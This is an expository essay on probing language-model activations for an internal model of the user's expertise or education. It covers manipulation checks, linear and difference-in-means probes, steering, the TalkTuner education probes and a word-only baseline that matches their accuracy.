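# Probing Language-Model Activations for an Internal Model of the User's Expertise

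## What it means for a chatbot to register a user's expertise, and how a probe looks for it

Chatbots built on large language models adjust their answers to the user. Asked about chest pain, the same assistant may reassure one user in plain words and discuss troponin levels with another, depending on what the conversation suggests about each. Some of this adjustment may depend on a user model, which is the information, correct or not, that a language model's internal state contains about its user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, use the term for what they read out of an open chatbot about its users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Expertise is closely related to education. It matters in practice because a medical assistant is hazardous if it defers to anyone who claims a title or gives less informative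 answers to people who sound uneducated. Researchers look for user models mostly with linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on the language model's activations.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an assistant defers more to experts. Each test prompt states a mistaken opinion about a heart drug and asks the assistant to confirm it. The experimenter adds "I am a cardiologist" to half of the prompts. This sentence is a credential cue, meaning text that states or implies the user's expertise. The assistant confirms the opinion equally often with and without the cue.

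The model may have represented the user as a cardiologist and the assistant corrected the mistake anyway, which would be good news. Or the sentence may not have led the model to represent the user as an expert, in which case the experiment never tested deference to experts. The answers look identical in both cases, and more prompts of the same kind will not distinguish them.

### Manipulation checks

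Psychologists face the same ambiguity when they try to change something they can only influence indirectly. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) gives the example of anxiety. A researcher who suspects that anxious people seek company cannot set a participant's anxiety to a chosen level, so the researcher shows a frightening film instead. Some participants may find the film silly. The usual precaution is a manipulation check, which tests, separately from the main outcome, whether the treatment changed what it was meant to change. Here, participants could rate their fear on a scale. If the film group is more afraid than the control group but no more likely to seek company, that is some evidence against the hypothesis. If both groups report the same fear, the film didn't work as intended, and the null result can't be used to judge the hypothesis.

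Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, distinguish four quantities: the treatment X, the internal attribute T that the treatment should change, the measurement M of that attribute, and the outcome Y. For a chatbot, X is the credential cue, T is the expertise the model has registered, M is a probe's score, and Y is the rate of deference. The experimenter can't observe T, only M = T + e, where e is measurement error. Han and Lee treat e as random, which is optimistic for probes because a probe can err in the same direction on every prompt containing the word "doctor".

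Asking the model about the user doesn't reliably show whether it registered the user's expertise while answering. Kane and Barabas (2018), in *No Harm in Checking*, recommend factual manipulation checks, questions about the content of an experiment that show whether a respondent was paying attention. The chatbot version is "What did the user say their job was?", but a competent model can pass by reading the answer in the conversation. "How much does this user know about cardiology?" gets closer, but Chen and colleagues warn that language models do not reliably report how they reach their answers. Hauser and colleagues also point out that asking people a question can start a process that would not otherwise have happened. Similarly, a model asked about the user's expertise may work it out from the text only then, even if it had not done so while answering about the drug. Putting the question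 in a separate copy of the conversation keeps it from affecting the main answer, but the model may still be working out the user's expertise only because it was asked.

Hauser and colleagues prefer measures that the participant doesn't notice, such as a continuous physiological recording. A probe can come very close to this because it can read numbers that the model already computes to produce its answer, and reading them doesn't change the answer.

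Psychologists disagree about whether manipulation checks are worth using. The abstract of *Quo Vadis, Methodology?* presents them as a critical test of an experiment's premises, while *Making inferential leaps* (2022) argues that they are at best uninformative about causes. Checks are most useful when an experiment produces a null result. Even then, Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017) point out in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, the change a check detects may be in a covariate of the variable the researcher cares about. They add that a failed check may only mean that the measurement was bad.

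Both objections also apply to probes. A probe score that rises when a user writes "I am a cardiologist" may reflect the medical topic, the formality of the prose, or the fact that cardiologists are adults, rather than the user's expertise. A score may also stay flat because the probe reads the wrong activations.

### Where a probe looks

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers called an embedding) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design in a way that most probing work now takes for granted. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that after L layers the vector for one token is

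h = e + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L

where e is the token's original embedding and each r is what one layer added. Depending on the size of the model, h has anywhere from hundreds of dimensions to tens of thousands. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer actively removes it.

A layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Information about "cardiologist" can therefore reach the question mark at the end of the prompt only through attention. The state at each position depends only on the text up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out, so a cue that comes after the question cannot change the states of the question's own tokens.

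An activation here means the residual stream at one token and one layer. The researcher has to choose both, and the choice affects what a successful probe shows. At the word "cardiologist" in an early layer, the activation is largely that word's embedding, so detecting the word there is unsurprising. At the last token before the answer begins, any information about the user must have come from earlier tokens.

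### The linear probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general recipe. Take a trained model, run text through it, save the activations, and train a second, separate classifier to predict some property of the text from them. When that classifier is linear, it is a linear probe. For a property with two values, expert and novice, the standard form is

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each dimension of h. The product w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total, w·h + b, to a number between 0 and 1. This number, p, is the probe's probability that the user is an expert. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b to bring p near 1 for prompts labeled "expert" and near 0 for the others, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights in w small.

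The researcher then measures accuracy on prompts that the probe has not seen. Near-copies of training prompts can inflate this accuracy. If forty prompts share a template and thirty of them are in the training set, the other ten are hardly new to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the same problem by keeping all the states from one chain of reasoning together, in either the training set or the test set.

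Researchers use linear probes, even though a bigger classifier would often score higher, because a bigger classifier can learn the task by itself. Belinkov describes a control for this in which the researcher scrambles the labels and trains the probe again. If the probe still does well, it has memorised its training data, and its accuracy reflects its own capacity more than what the model represents. Linear probes tend to memorise less than non-linear ones. Linearity offers only limited protection when probing for expertise, though, because "expert" is easy to infer from a word like "cardiologist". A linear probe on activations that carry word identities can amount to a list of job titles with a positive weight on each.

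### A direction, a score and a push

An even simpler way to get a direction from labelled activations is to subtract the average activation for the novice prompts from the average for the expert prompts. The result is the difference-in-means direction. Dividing it by its length gives a vector v of length 1, and the projection v·h measures how far an activation h lies along that direction.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. The numbers below are invented.

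| Prompt contains | Activation h | Score v·h |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a pharmacist" | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| "I teach physiology" | (3, 6) | 6.6 |
| "I never took biology" | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| "I know nothing about medicine" | (2, 0) | 1.2 |

The expert average is (4, 5) and the novice average is (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The score of the pharmacist prompt is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and the other scores follow in the same way. The expert scores average 6.4 and the novice scores average 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9.

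The drug question alone gives the activation (1, 3), with a score of 3.0. Adding "I am a cardiologist" before the question changes the activation to (2, 4) and the score to 4.4. The cue moves the activation by 1.4 along the direction, from the novice side of the midpoint to the expert side. A probe with w = v and b = −3.9 would estimate the probability that the user is an expert as 0.29 without the cue and 0.62 with it.

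A logistic probe trained on the four prompts would learn a slightly different direction from v. With a light penalty, it would settle near (0.71, 0.71), because training pushes its boundary towards the middle of the gap between the groups, regardless of where their averages lie. The two directions differ by only a few degrees in this two-dimensional example, but the difference can be much larger in thousands of dimensions, so two researchers with the same data can report different vectors as "the expertise direction".

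Researchers can also use the direction v to change the model's activation, which is called steering. They replace h with h + αv while the model is running, and the remaining layers continue from the altered activation. Chen and colleagues use the same formula but write N for the strength α. For the cardiologist prompt at (2, 4), setting α = −1.4 changes the activation to (1.16, 2.88), and the score returns to 3.0, its value without the cue.

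Since v has length 1, v·(h + αv) always equals v·h + α, so the score had to drop by 1.4. The drop is therefore no evidence that the push affected the model's behavior, which can only be judged from the text the model goes on to produce.

The steered activation also differs from the prompt's activation without the cue, (1, 3), by a remainder of (0.16, −0.12). The remainder is whatever else the cue sentence changed, and in a real model it would include most of what distinguishes these particular words from others. This is useful because steering can in principle cancel the cue's shift along the expertise direction while leaving its other effects in place. The size of the steering matters too. With α = 20 the activation would be (14, 20), far from every prompt in the example, so a strange answer would be little evidence of what the model does with ordinary users.

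### Three claims that "registered" can hide

The claim that a model registered a credential may mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

- Recovery: someone who has the activations can recover the words of the cue from them.
- Registration: the model has computed something about the user's expertise.
- Use: what the model has computed about the user's expertise affects the answer.

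For the purposes of a manipulation check, a model has registered a credential cue when it has formed a representation of the user's expertise from the cue, rather than only storing the words.

Recovery is nearly trivial. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models of this kind, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The squared distance between the final states of two prompts is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. Some setting of the parameters always separates the two prompts, which rules out the first case. Random initialisation then misses the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the model into it.

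They call activations "the prompt in disguise" and also give a procedure for recovering the text from the activations of all tokens at one layer. The procedure tries each word in the vocabulary as the first token, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position.

The theorem implies that the activations for the cardiologist prompt must differ with and without the cue, as they would if the added sentence were "I am left-handed". A probe that can tell the two versions apart therefore confirms that the text reached the model, which nobody doubted. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a single linear direction separates the activations across many questions, so a successful linear probe also shows that the difference is easy to read. But this still doesn't show that the model represents the user's expertise rather than just the stated job title.

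Registration is harder to define, partly because no representation carries more information about a target than the input it came from, a result from information theory that Garg (2026) repeats in *How High Is 0.6?*. The activations can therefore change the form of the prompt's information about the user's expertise but can't add to it. *Before the Choice* (2026) aims to find out how existing information "becomes represented, organized, and potentially used by the model". A model that has registered expertise should treat cues alike even when they share no vocabulary, such as "I am a cardiologist" and a question phrased the way only a specialist would phrase it. It should also treat sentences differently when they share vocabulary but don't indicate the same expertise. "My cardiologist put me on this" comes from a patient, so a direction that scores this user as an expert is probably responding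 to the word "cardiologist".

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they could in principle get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its own purposes. The third criterion still seems useful as a practical test for a user model, because it distinguishes a representation of the user's expertise, which can be wrong about the user, from a stored copy of the sentence "I am a cardiologist", which can't be because it isn't about the user.

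Neither of the others shows that the model uses the information. Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that the probe is disconnected from the model once the activations are saved, so it may find something that plays no part in the model's predictions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes between information being available and the model causally using it. Steering is the obvious test, but it can mislead in both directions. If a push along v changes the answer, the direction can influence the answer, but the cue may not normally work through it. A push with no effect may have missed the representation the model uses. According to *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), a network can hold two copies of the same property, with the probe reading one and the later layers relying on the other, so intervening on the probe's copy can make a property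 the model uses look unused.

An experimenter who finds no effect on deference needs to show that the model registered the user's expertise. Requiring an effect on deference as evidence would be a mistake, because the absence of that effect is what needs explaining. An effect on something else would help a great deal. If steering along the direction makes the answers more or less technical, the direction is at least part of what the model uses to produce them, and a cue that moves the probe's score by a comparable amount has probably been registered.

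### True, claimed and believed expertise

"Expertise" can mean three different things here. True expertise is what the user knows. Claimed expertise is what the text says or implies they know. Believed expertise is the level that the user model encodes. "Believed" is shorthand, since *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use for an internal state to count as a belief, and a probe score alone falls far short of meeting those criteria.

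A user's true expertise, the expertise they claim, and the expertise the model encodes can easily differ. An actor who types "I am a cardiologist" claims expertise they lack, while a cardiologist who asks a lazy one-line question has expertise but doesn't claim it. In either case, the model may encode something different from both the true and the claimed expertise.

The meaning of a probe's accuracy depends on where its training labels come from. If they come from sentences in which users state their jobs, the probe learns to predict what users claim. If they come from qualifications the researcher has verified, the probe learns to predict users' actual qualifications, as far as the activations allow. A probe that perfectly read the model's estimate of a user's expertise would then be marked wrong wherever that estimate was wrong. Neither set of labels records the model's estimate, which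 is what the manipulation check is meant to measure.

The experimenter wrote every prompt in the deference experiment, so there is no real user whose true expertise could be measured. The design fixes claimed expertise, which leaves only believed expertise unknown. Each prompt pairs "I am a cardiologist" with a mistake about a heart drug that a cardiologist would be unlikely to make, which gives the model some reason to doubt the claim. The null result therefore has a third possible explanation, besides the two given at the start. The model may have registered the user as someone who claims to be a cardiologist but probably isn't, and a probe trained on uncontradicted self-descriptions could easily give that user a high score.

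## The education probes of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues needed conversations labelled with the user's level of education to train their education probe. Real chat logs rarely have these labels, so the researchers had two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, write conversations in which the user had assigned characteristics. The education set contains 4,500 of these conversations in three classes: some schooling, high school, and college or more.

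The labels record the role that a chatbot was instructed to play, not a real person's education, and the simulated user often doesn't state an education level. A chatbot playing someone who left school early will rely on a stereotype, perhaps writing simple questions with a few spelling mistakes. This is less of a problem if the aim is to find out what Llama-2-Chat infers about its users, because those inferences probably draw on the same stereotypes. A bigger problem would arise if the classes also differed in ways unrelated to education, such as a favourite opening phrase in one class, since a probe will use anything that separates them.

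Chen and colleagues checked the labels by having GPT-4, a stronger model, infer the users' attributes from the conversations. GPT-4 couldn't determine a user's education unless it was stated in the conversation. It may have declined to guess, as chatbots often do with personal characteristics. But if it was unable to infer education, a probe that succeeds on conversations without such a statement must be using something that a careful reader wouldn't accept as evidence. The check therefore supports the education labels mainly where the user states their education, and in those conversations a probe could succeed by detecting a word like "college".

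### Two positions for the probe

Chen and colleagues studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters. They trained one-versus-rest probes, which means a separate logistic classifier to distinguish each class ("some schooling", "high school" and "college or more") from the other two. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For example, if the scores are 0.10 for some schooling, 0.35 for high school and 0.80 for college, the prediction is college. The scores need not add up to 1, because each classifier computes its score independently.

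The probes therefore don't give a single education direction. Each class has its own weight vector, and the "college" vector points away from both of the other classes at once. Computing a novice-to-expert score like the one described earlier would take a further step, such as subtracting the "some schooling" vector from the "college" vector.

Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes that read the residual stream at different positions. For the reading probes, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" after the conversation, with the attribute filled in, and took the activation at its last token. For the control probes, they added nothing and took the activation at the end of the user's own message. "Control" here refers to controlling the chatbot, not to a control condition, since they preferred these probes for steering.

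On validation conversations, the education reading probe was right 96% of the time and the control probe 93%. Guessing among three equally common classes would be right 33% of the time.

### What the added sentence does

A language model uses its activation at the last token to predict the next one. After "I think the education level of this user is", the natural next words are an education level, so the reading probe takes its measurement just as the model is about to name the user's education level. The added sentence can't alter the activations of the user's message, which comes first, but it creates new ones that don't exist when the chatbot just answers the user. Like the direct questions that Hauser and colleagues warn about, it may prompt the model to make the inference that the probe then detects.

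Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied this technique, which they called "prompted probing", in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They trained linear probes on a ChatGPT-4o model to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive or negative sentiment in passages of text. They compared probes that read the last token of the passage with probes that read the last token of the whole prompt after a question was added, such as whether the passage contained violence. Adding the question improved the probes, most of all when they had few training examples.

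The question could help in two ways. It could bring information that the model had already computed at earlier tokens to the place where the probe reads, or it could make the model compute something new. Tillman and Mossing have some evidence for the first. They also tried a method that asks no question and takes the strongest response of each of many learned features across all the tokens of the passage. That method can only collect what is already there in a fairly simple form, and with enough training data it did about as well as prompted probing. They leave open whether prompted and unprompted probes rely on the same representations.

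More recent work separates the effects of different parts of the added text. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious requests and tested them on datasets not used in training. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random malicious request above a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean lowered the average AUC by 0.1 points. An instruction to classify the request as malicious or benign raised it by 3.8 points, and an instruction to classify it as "A" or "B", with no explanation of the letters, raised it by 3.6. The pattern was similar on Gemma-4-12B, except that the ocean fact also helped a little. The gains on Qwen3.5-9B were small because its probes were already close to the maximum AUC.

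The "A or B" instruction doesn't mention malice, so its result is hard to explain if the added text works by telling the model what to infer. The result fits better with the idea that the model has already represented the difference and that asking it to classify makes the difference easier to read. This may not carry over to education. Developers train chatbots to notice harmful requests, so harmfulness is an obvious way to sort prompts into two groups. An instruction that doesn't name education is much less likely to make a user's education readable.

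In Chen and colleagues' data, the control probe reached 93% accuracy with no added sentence. Adding the sentence raised accuracy by only three percentage points, so most of what the reading probe found was already readable without it. However, the role-played users may be unusually easy to classify, and the sentence could help far more when the credential cue is subtle. David and Fomin found that the classification instruction helped most where the probe was weakest without it, although part of that pattern is unavoidable because a probe near 100% can't improve much.

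A small project on the forum LessWrong, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users and Know It*, used 600 of Chen and colleagues' age conversations and the same kind of added sentence with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Some of the probes reached 95% accuracy, but when asked outright for the user's age group, the model overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the assigned age. So, at least in this model, the probes can't have relied only on the answer the model was about to give. A commenter suspected that the added sentence leaked information to the probe. The sentence was the same for every user, so it couldn't reveal the age group by itself, but it could still have prompted the model to infer it.

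For the cardiologist experiment, the control position is the better choice because the activation there is part of the computation that produces the answer. A reading probe would be a useful second measurement. If the cue raised the reading probe's score but left the control probe's score unchanged, the likely explanation would be that the model can infer expertise from the cue when prompted to, but did not do so when it answered the drug question.

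### Steering the answers

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the directions they had found could change what the chatbot wrote. They used 30 questions for education. While the model was answering, they added a probe's weight vector, multiplied by 8, to the activations in layers 20 to 29. They gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to the same question, produced under different settings of the user's education, and asked it to match each answer to its education level.

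GPT-4 correctly matched all 30 pairs when the steering used the control probes and 26 (87%) when it used the reading probes. A judge who guessed would match half of the pairs correctly on average, and would match all 30 about once in a billion attempts, so the steering changed the answers in a way that GPT-4 associates with education.

With only thirty questions, the exact rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 88% to 100% for 30 out of 30, and 69% to 96% for 26 out of 30. If both tests used the same questions, the two sets of probes differed on four of them. If the two sets were equally effective, all four differences would favour the same set by chance one time in eight, so the education results alone don't establish that control probes steer better. The study's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, reports as a general finding that the most accurate probes for reading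 were not the most effective for control. It adds that earlier work on chatbots' representations of their own states found the same.

A plausible reason is that the reading probe was trained on activations that follow the added sentence, so part of its direction may be specific to a model that is about to name an education level. The control probe was trained on activations from ordinary conversation, which are more like the ones that steering alters. If so, accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a probe for a manipulation check, because the reading probe's extra accuracy may come from a state that the model is never in when it answers users.

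The success rates compare two trained directions with each other, and neither with a random direction. Random pushes of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on having found the right direction. The paired design already rules out the possibility that any large disturbance would pass the test, because garbled answers would give the judge no reason to match them correctly. But one random direction might make answers shorter on all 30 questions, and if GPT-4 associates short answers with less education, that direction could score 30 out of 30, or its opposite 0 out of 30. The confidence interval above allows for the choice of questions but not for the choice of direction, so a good control would use many random directions. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), a later study of user models, included random pushes of matched size, which changed the model's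 apparent beliefs about users less often than the study's trained directions did.

As Chen and colleagues pushed the model harder towards treating the user as upper-class, it recommended progressively more expensive New York apartments and cars. This smooth increase is hard to attribute to random disruption. However, the result concerns socioeconomic status, and the education test used only one strength.

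It is also unclear how the size of the push compares with the effect of a real cue. The push in each of ten layers is a probe's weight vector multiplied by a strength of 8, and the vector's length depends on how the probe was trained. Interpreting the push requires knowing how far a sentence such as "I have a chemistry degree" moves the activations along the same directions. If the sentence moves them only a twentieth as far, the steering result is little evidence of whether it would affect the chatbot's answers.

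### Nineteen real users

The study's practical purpose was to build a dashboard called TalkTuner, which shows the probes' estimates of the user beside the chat, updates them after every turn, and lets the user change them. Chen and colleagues tried it with 19 people, which also tested whether probes trained on role-played users work on real ones.

The estimates became more accurate as the conversations went on, and after six turns they were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below the 94% to 98% that the reading probes achieved on role-played users. The 78% is hard to interpret because the participants were mostly highly educated. In a hypothetical breakdown where 17 of the 19 had been to college, 17 were in the "adult" age class, and about half were men, a dashboard that always displayed "adult, male, college" would be right about 76% of the time. A sample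 like this can't do much to distinguish a good education probe from one that always outputs "college". The improvement over the conversation is better evidence, since a fixed guess would not have improved.

Chen and colleagues also observed that a probe's reading could be wrong about the user yet match the chatbot's behavior. For example, a participant with a doctorate might type short, casual questions and get very simple explanations while the dashboard shows "high school". This counts as an error when accuracy is calculated, even though the probe may have read the model's estimate correctly.

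The observation also makes the probe harder to refute, because a wrong reading can be attributed to the model's own mistake rather than counted against the probe. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance how the chatbot should behave towards each kind of user, then checking whether its answers fit the probe's reading or the user's actual education when the two differ. Nineteen participants would provide few such cases.

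Some participants noticed that the chatbot gave women shorter and less detailed answers than men, and discoveries like this often reduced participants' trust in it. Eight of the 19 said they were surprised that the user model existed or that it was so accurate.

### More models, and real comments

The original results came from one chatbot. In a 2025 workshop follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues examined several open-weight chatbots and found linear directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in all of them. They used causal mediation analysis to split the path from the user's words to the chatbot's answer into two steps. They used probes to measure how the words affected the chatbot's model of the user, and steering, this time with 120 requests, to measure how that model affected the answer.

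Chen and colleagues also compared steering with putting the information about the user in the prompt, and reported that both had the same effects on the answers. This comparison is more informative than one with the judge's 50% chance level. It suggests that the steered model behaves much as it would if the user had stated the attribute, which an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to achieve.

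Even so, "I have a chemistry degree" could raise the probe's score but make the answer more technical for a different reason, such as the word "chemistry" making technical vocabulary more likely. A stricter test would use steering to cancel the sentence's effect on the user model, as in the earlier cardiologist example, and check whether the answer is still more technical.

The follow-up also includes a test on text written by people. Without further training, probes trained on the role-played conversations predicted Reddit users' self-reported gender from their comments with 89.5% accuracy. Quirks in how GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write can't explain this accuracy, since neither model wrote the comments. Education may be harder to predict than gender, since men and women on Reddit often discuss different subjects and a probe could infer much about gender from the subject alone.

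### Inference or vocabulary

None of these results rules out the possibility that the probes are accurate simply because they pick up telltale words. Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation by pointing out that accuracy rises with depth. The words are represented in the model from the first layer onwards, so a probe that only detected them should do well in early layers. If a probe does better in later layers, the model has presumably computed something in between.

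This argument would be stronger if the probes read the activations of the telltale words themselves, but both sets of probes read a single token at the end of the text. For the reading probe, that token is the word "is" in every conversation. Its embedding before the first layer is identical for all users, so a probe there can do no better than chance. Information about which words the user typed reaches that token only in later layers. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth whether the probe detected a model of the user's education or only the user's words.

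Researchers could strengthen this argument by training another probe at the same token to detect something purely verbal, such as whether the user mentioned a day of the week. If that probe were most accurate at layer 8 and the education probe at layer 20, the difference would need an explanation. The LessWrong project shows why this comparison is necessary. Its age probes also became more accurate with depth, yet they responded strongly to stereotyped nouns. A message about dinosaurs and candy activated the "child" direction, and one about retirement activated the "older adult" direction. Removing words from the messages confirmed that the nouns caused these responses.

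In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues measured the influence of individual words more systematically by deleting one word at a time from the user's input and recording how much the probe's prediction changed. This shows which words a prediction depends on, which helps when checking a credential cue. If deleting "cardiologist" barely changes the score, the score depends on something else in the prompt.

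A change in prediction after an important word is deleted doesn't distinguish inference from vocabulary, because a classifier that only counted words would also change its prediction. Deleting the same word from different sentences would be a better test. In a linear classifier that adds up a weight for each word, removing "cardiologist" always changes the total by the same amount. If the model has inferred who the user is, the deletion should lower an expertise score much more in "I am a cardiologist" than in a patient's "My cardiologist put me on this".

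The follow-up paper acknowledges the difficulty of reading subtle cues in the presence of confounding variables. The confounding looks severe in the 2024 conversations. Garg found that a classifier given only the text, without Llama-2-Chat's activations, was more accurate than the control probe on all four attributes.

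## Testing the education probes against a classifier that sees only the words

To repeat the prediction task without a language model, Garg converted each conversation that Chen and colleagues released into counts of words and character fragments, then trained ordinary classifiers on those counts to predict the same labels. The best classifier predicted education with 97% accuracy, compared with 96% and 93% for the published probes, which used Llama-2-Chat's activations.

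The counts cover single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and runs of two to four characters. Garg weighted them by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies a fragment's count in a conversation by a factor that shrinks as more conversations in the dataset contain that fragment. In the simplest version, the factor is log(N/n), where N is the number of conversations and n is the number that contain the fragment. A word that appears in every conversation gets a factor of 0, and one that appears in 1% of them gets 4.6.

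Garg tried linear and non-linear classifiers on these numbers, and a linear one did best for every attribute. The 97% therefore comes from weighted sums with a fixed weight for each fragment. Such a classifier has no representation of a user, and its only information about the word "college" is which labels the word tends to appear with.

The instructions used to generate the conversations explain much of this. Chen and colleagues had chatbots write the conversations and told them to make each one reflect the user's education, directly or indirectly. In about a third of the instructions, they added that the user might mention a diploma or degree.

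Plain statements of education can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 could not determine the education of users who didn't state it. Llama-2-Chat was right only 60% of the time when Chen and colleagues asked it outright to choose among the three levels, though refusals may account for some of the misses. Unlike either chatbot, the word-only classifier had thousands of labelled examples that could teach it how this particular dataset was written. Some of its accuracy probably comes from spurious lexical correlates, words that go with a label in one dataset but aren't good evidence for it elsewhere. A probe trained on the same labels could use these words too.

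Balancing the classes by hand removes only the differences that a researcher thinks of. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) probed for sycophancy, or agreement with the user at the expense of truth, in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They controlled for topic, phrasing and length, among other things, but still expected subtle differences between their classes.

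### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg's proposal is to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is how well a restricted set of inputs, O, predicts the target T. The ceiling is how well the full input, I, predicts it. For a numerical target they are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Each is the share of the variation in T that an ideal predictor could explain from those inputs. For targets that are classes, such as education levels, Garg uses accuracy instead. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is

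U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that only matches the score achievable from the restricted inputs (the floor) has U = 0, and one that reaches the score achievable from the full input (the ceiling) has U = 1. For example, with a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.90, a probe that scores 0.75 has U = 0.5.

For the chatbot conversations, O is the list of fragment counts and I is the conversation itself. Garg uses a practical floor, the accuracy that a simple classifier can reach when trained on the probe's own training examples. A floor based on an ideal reader would equal the ceiling by definition, because such a reader could recover nearly everything from the fragments. The headroom above the practical floor is what the language model could add, through knowledge from its training or through computation. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for these conversations and set it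 to 1.

| Attribute | Word-only floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | U, reading | U, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

Every reading probe lies within the floor's interval, and every control probe lies below the floor's best estimate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both the most common class and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. By that rule, the accuracy of the education probes is not evidence of such information.

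A better text classifier might score higher than the text-only baselines reported here. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried four text-only inputs, one of which was just the number of characters in the prompt, and compared its probes with whichever input did best.

### Why U is unstable here

The rounded figures for gender give U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, close to the reported 0.27. For education they give (0.96 − 0.97) / (1 − 0.97) = −0.33, while Garg reports −0.24. Rounding explains this mismatch, since an unrounded floor of 0.9678 reproduces both education values in the table.

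Even with that floor, U is uncertain because the published probe accuracy is rounded to two decimal places. A reported 0.96 could be anything from 0.955 to 0.965, so U could be anything from −0.40 to −0.09.

Sampling error matters more. Chen and colleagues measured the education probes on 900 conversations, so the standard error of the 0.96 accuracy is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 900) = 0.0065, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.947 to 0.973. Dividing that margin of ±0.013 by the headroom of 0.032 gives a margin of ±0.40 in U, so −0.24 is indistinguishable from zero. If the headroom were 0.5, the same error would move U by less than 0.03.

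U also depends on the assumed ceiling. Some of the role-played users could plausibly belong to two education classes, so even an ideal reader might not reach 1. Lowering the ceiling from 1 to 0.98 would change the education probe's U from −0.24 to −0.64.

Garg therefore relies on the raw accuracies for these four attributes. For education, the reading probe and the word-only classifier are tied. The control probe is worse than the classifier, because its interval, about 0.913 to 0.947, lies entirely below the classifier's. If anything, the comparison favors the probes, because Chen and colleagues chose the best layer using the same validation conversations on which they reported accuracy, while Garg chose among classifiers using separate data.

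A probe can score below the floor set by the word-only classifier even though the model computes its activations from the same text. The control probe is a linear classifier that takes 5,120 activation values from one token, so it can use only the information that is linearly readable there. The word-only classifier receives every fragment of the conversation as input.

### Where the cues are

Garg also trained classifiers on the user's turns alone. These baselines scored 0.98 for age, 0.91 for gender, 0.98 for education and 0.95 for socioeconomic status, almost the same as with the whole conversation. The user's words are therefore enough to explain the result, even if the chatbot gave simpler replies to users with less schooling.

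A harder test trains the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tests it on those written by Llama-2-Chat. The baseline score then falls to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Garg infers that the classifier relies partly on the writing style of the chatbot that generated the text.

This is convincing for age and socioeconomic status, where classifiers trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reached 0.93 and 0.97. It is less convincing for gender, where the same comparison gives only 0.77. The words in Llama-2-Chat's gender conversations seem less informative whichever chatbot's text the classifier is trained on, although a smaller training set could also explain the low figure.

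No such test exists for education, because the released education conversations all come from GPT-3.5. The floor of 0.97 and the probes' 96% and 93% may all partly reflect that chatbot's habits.

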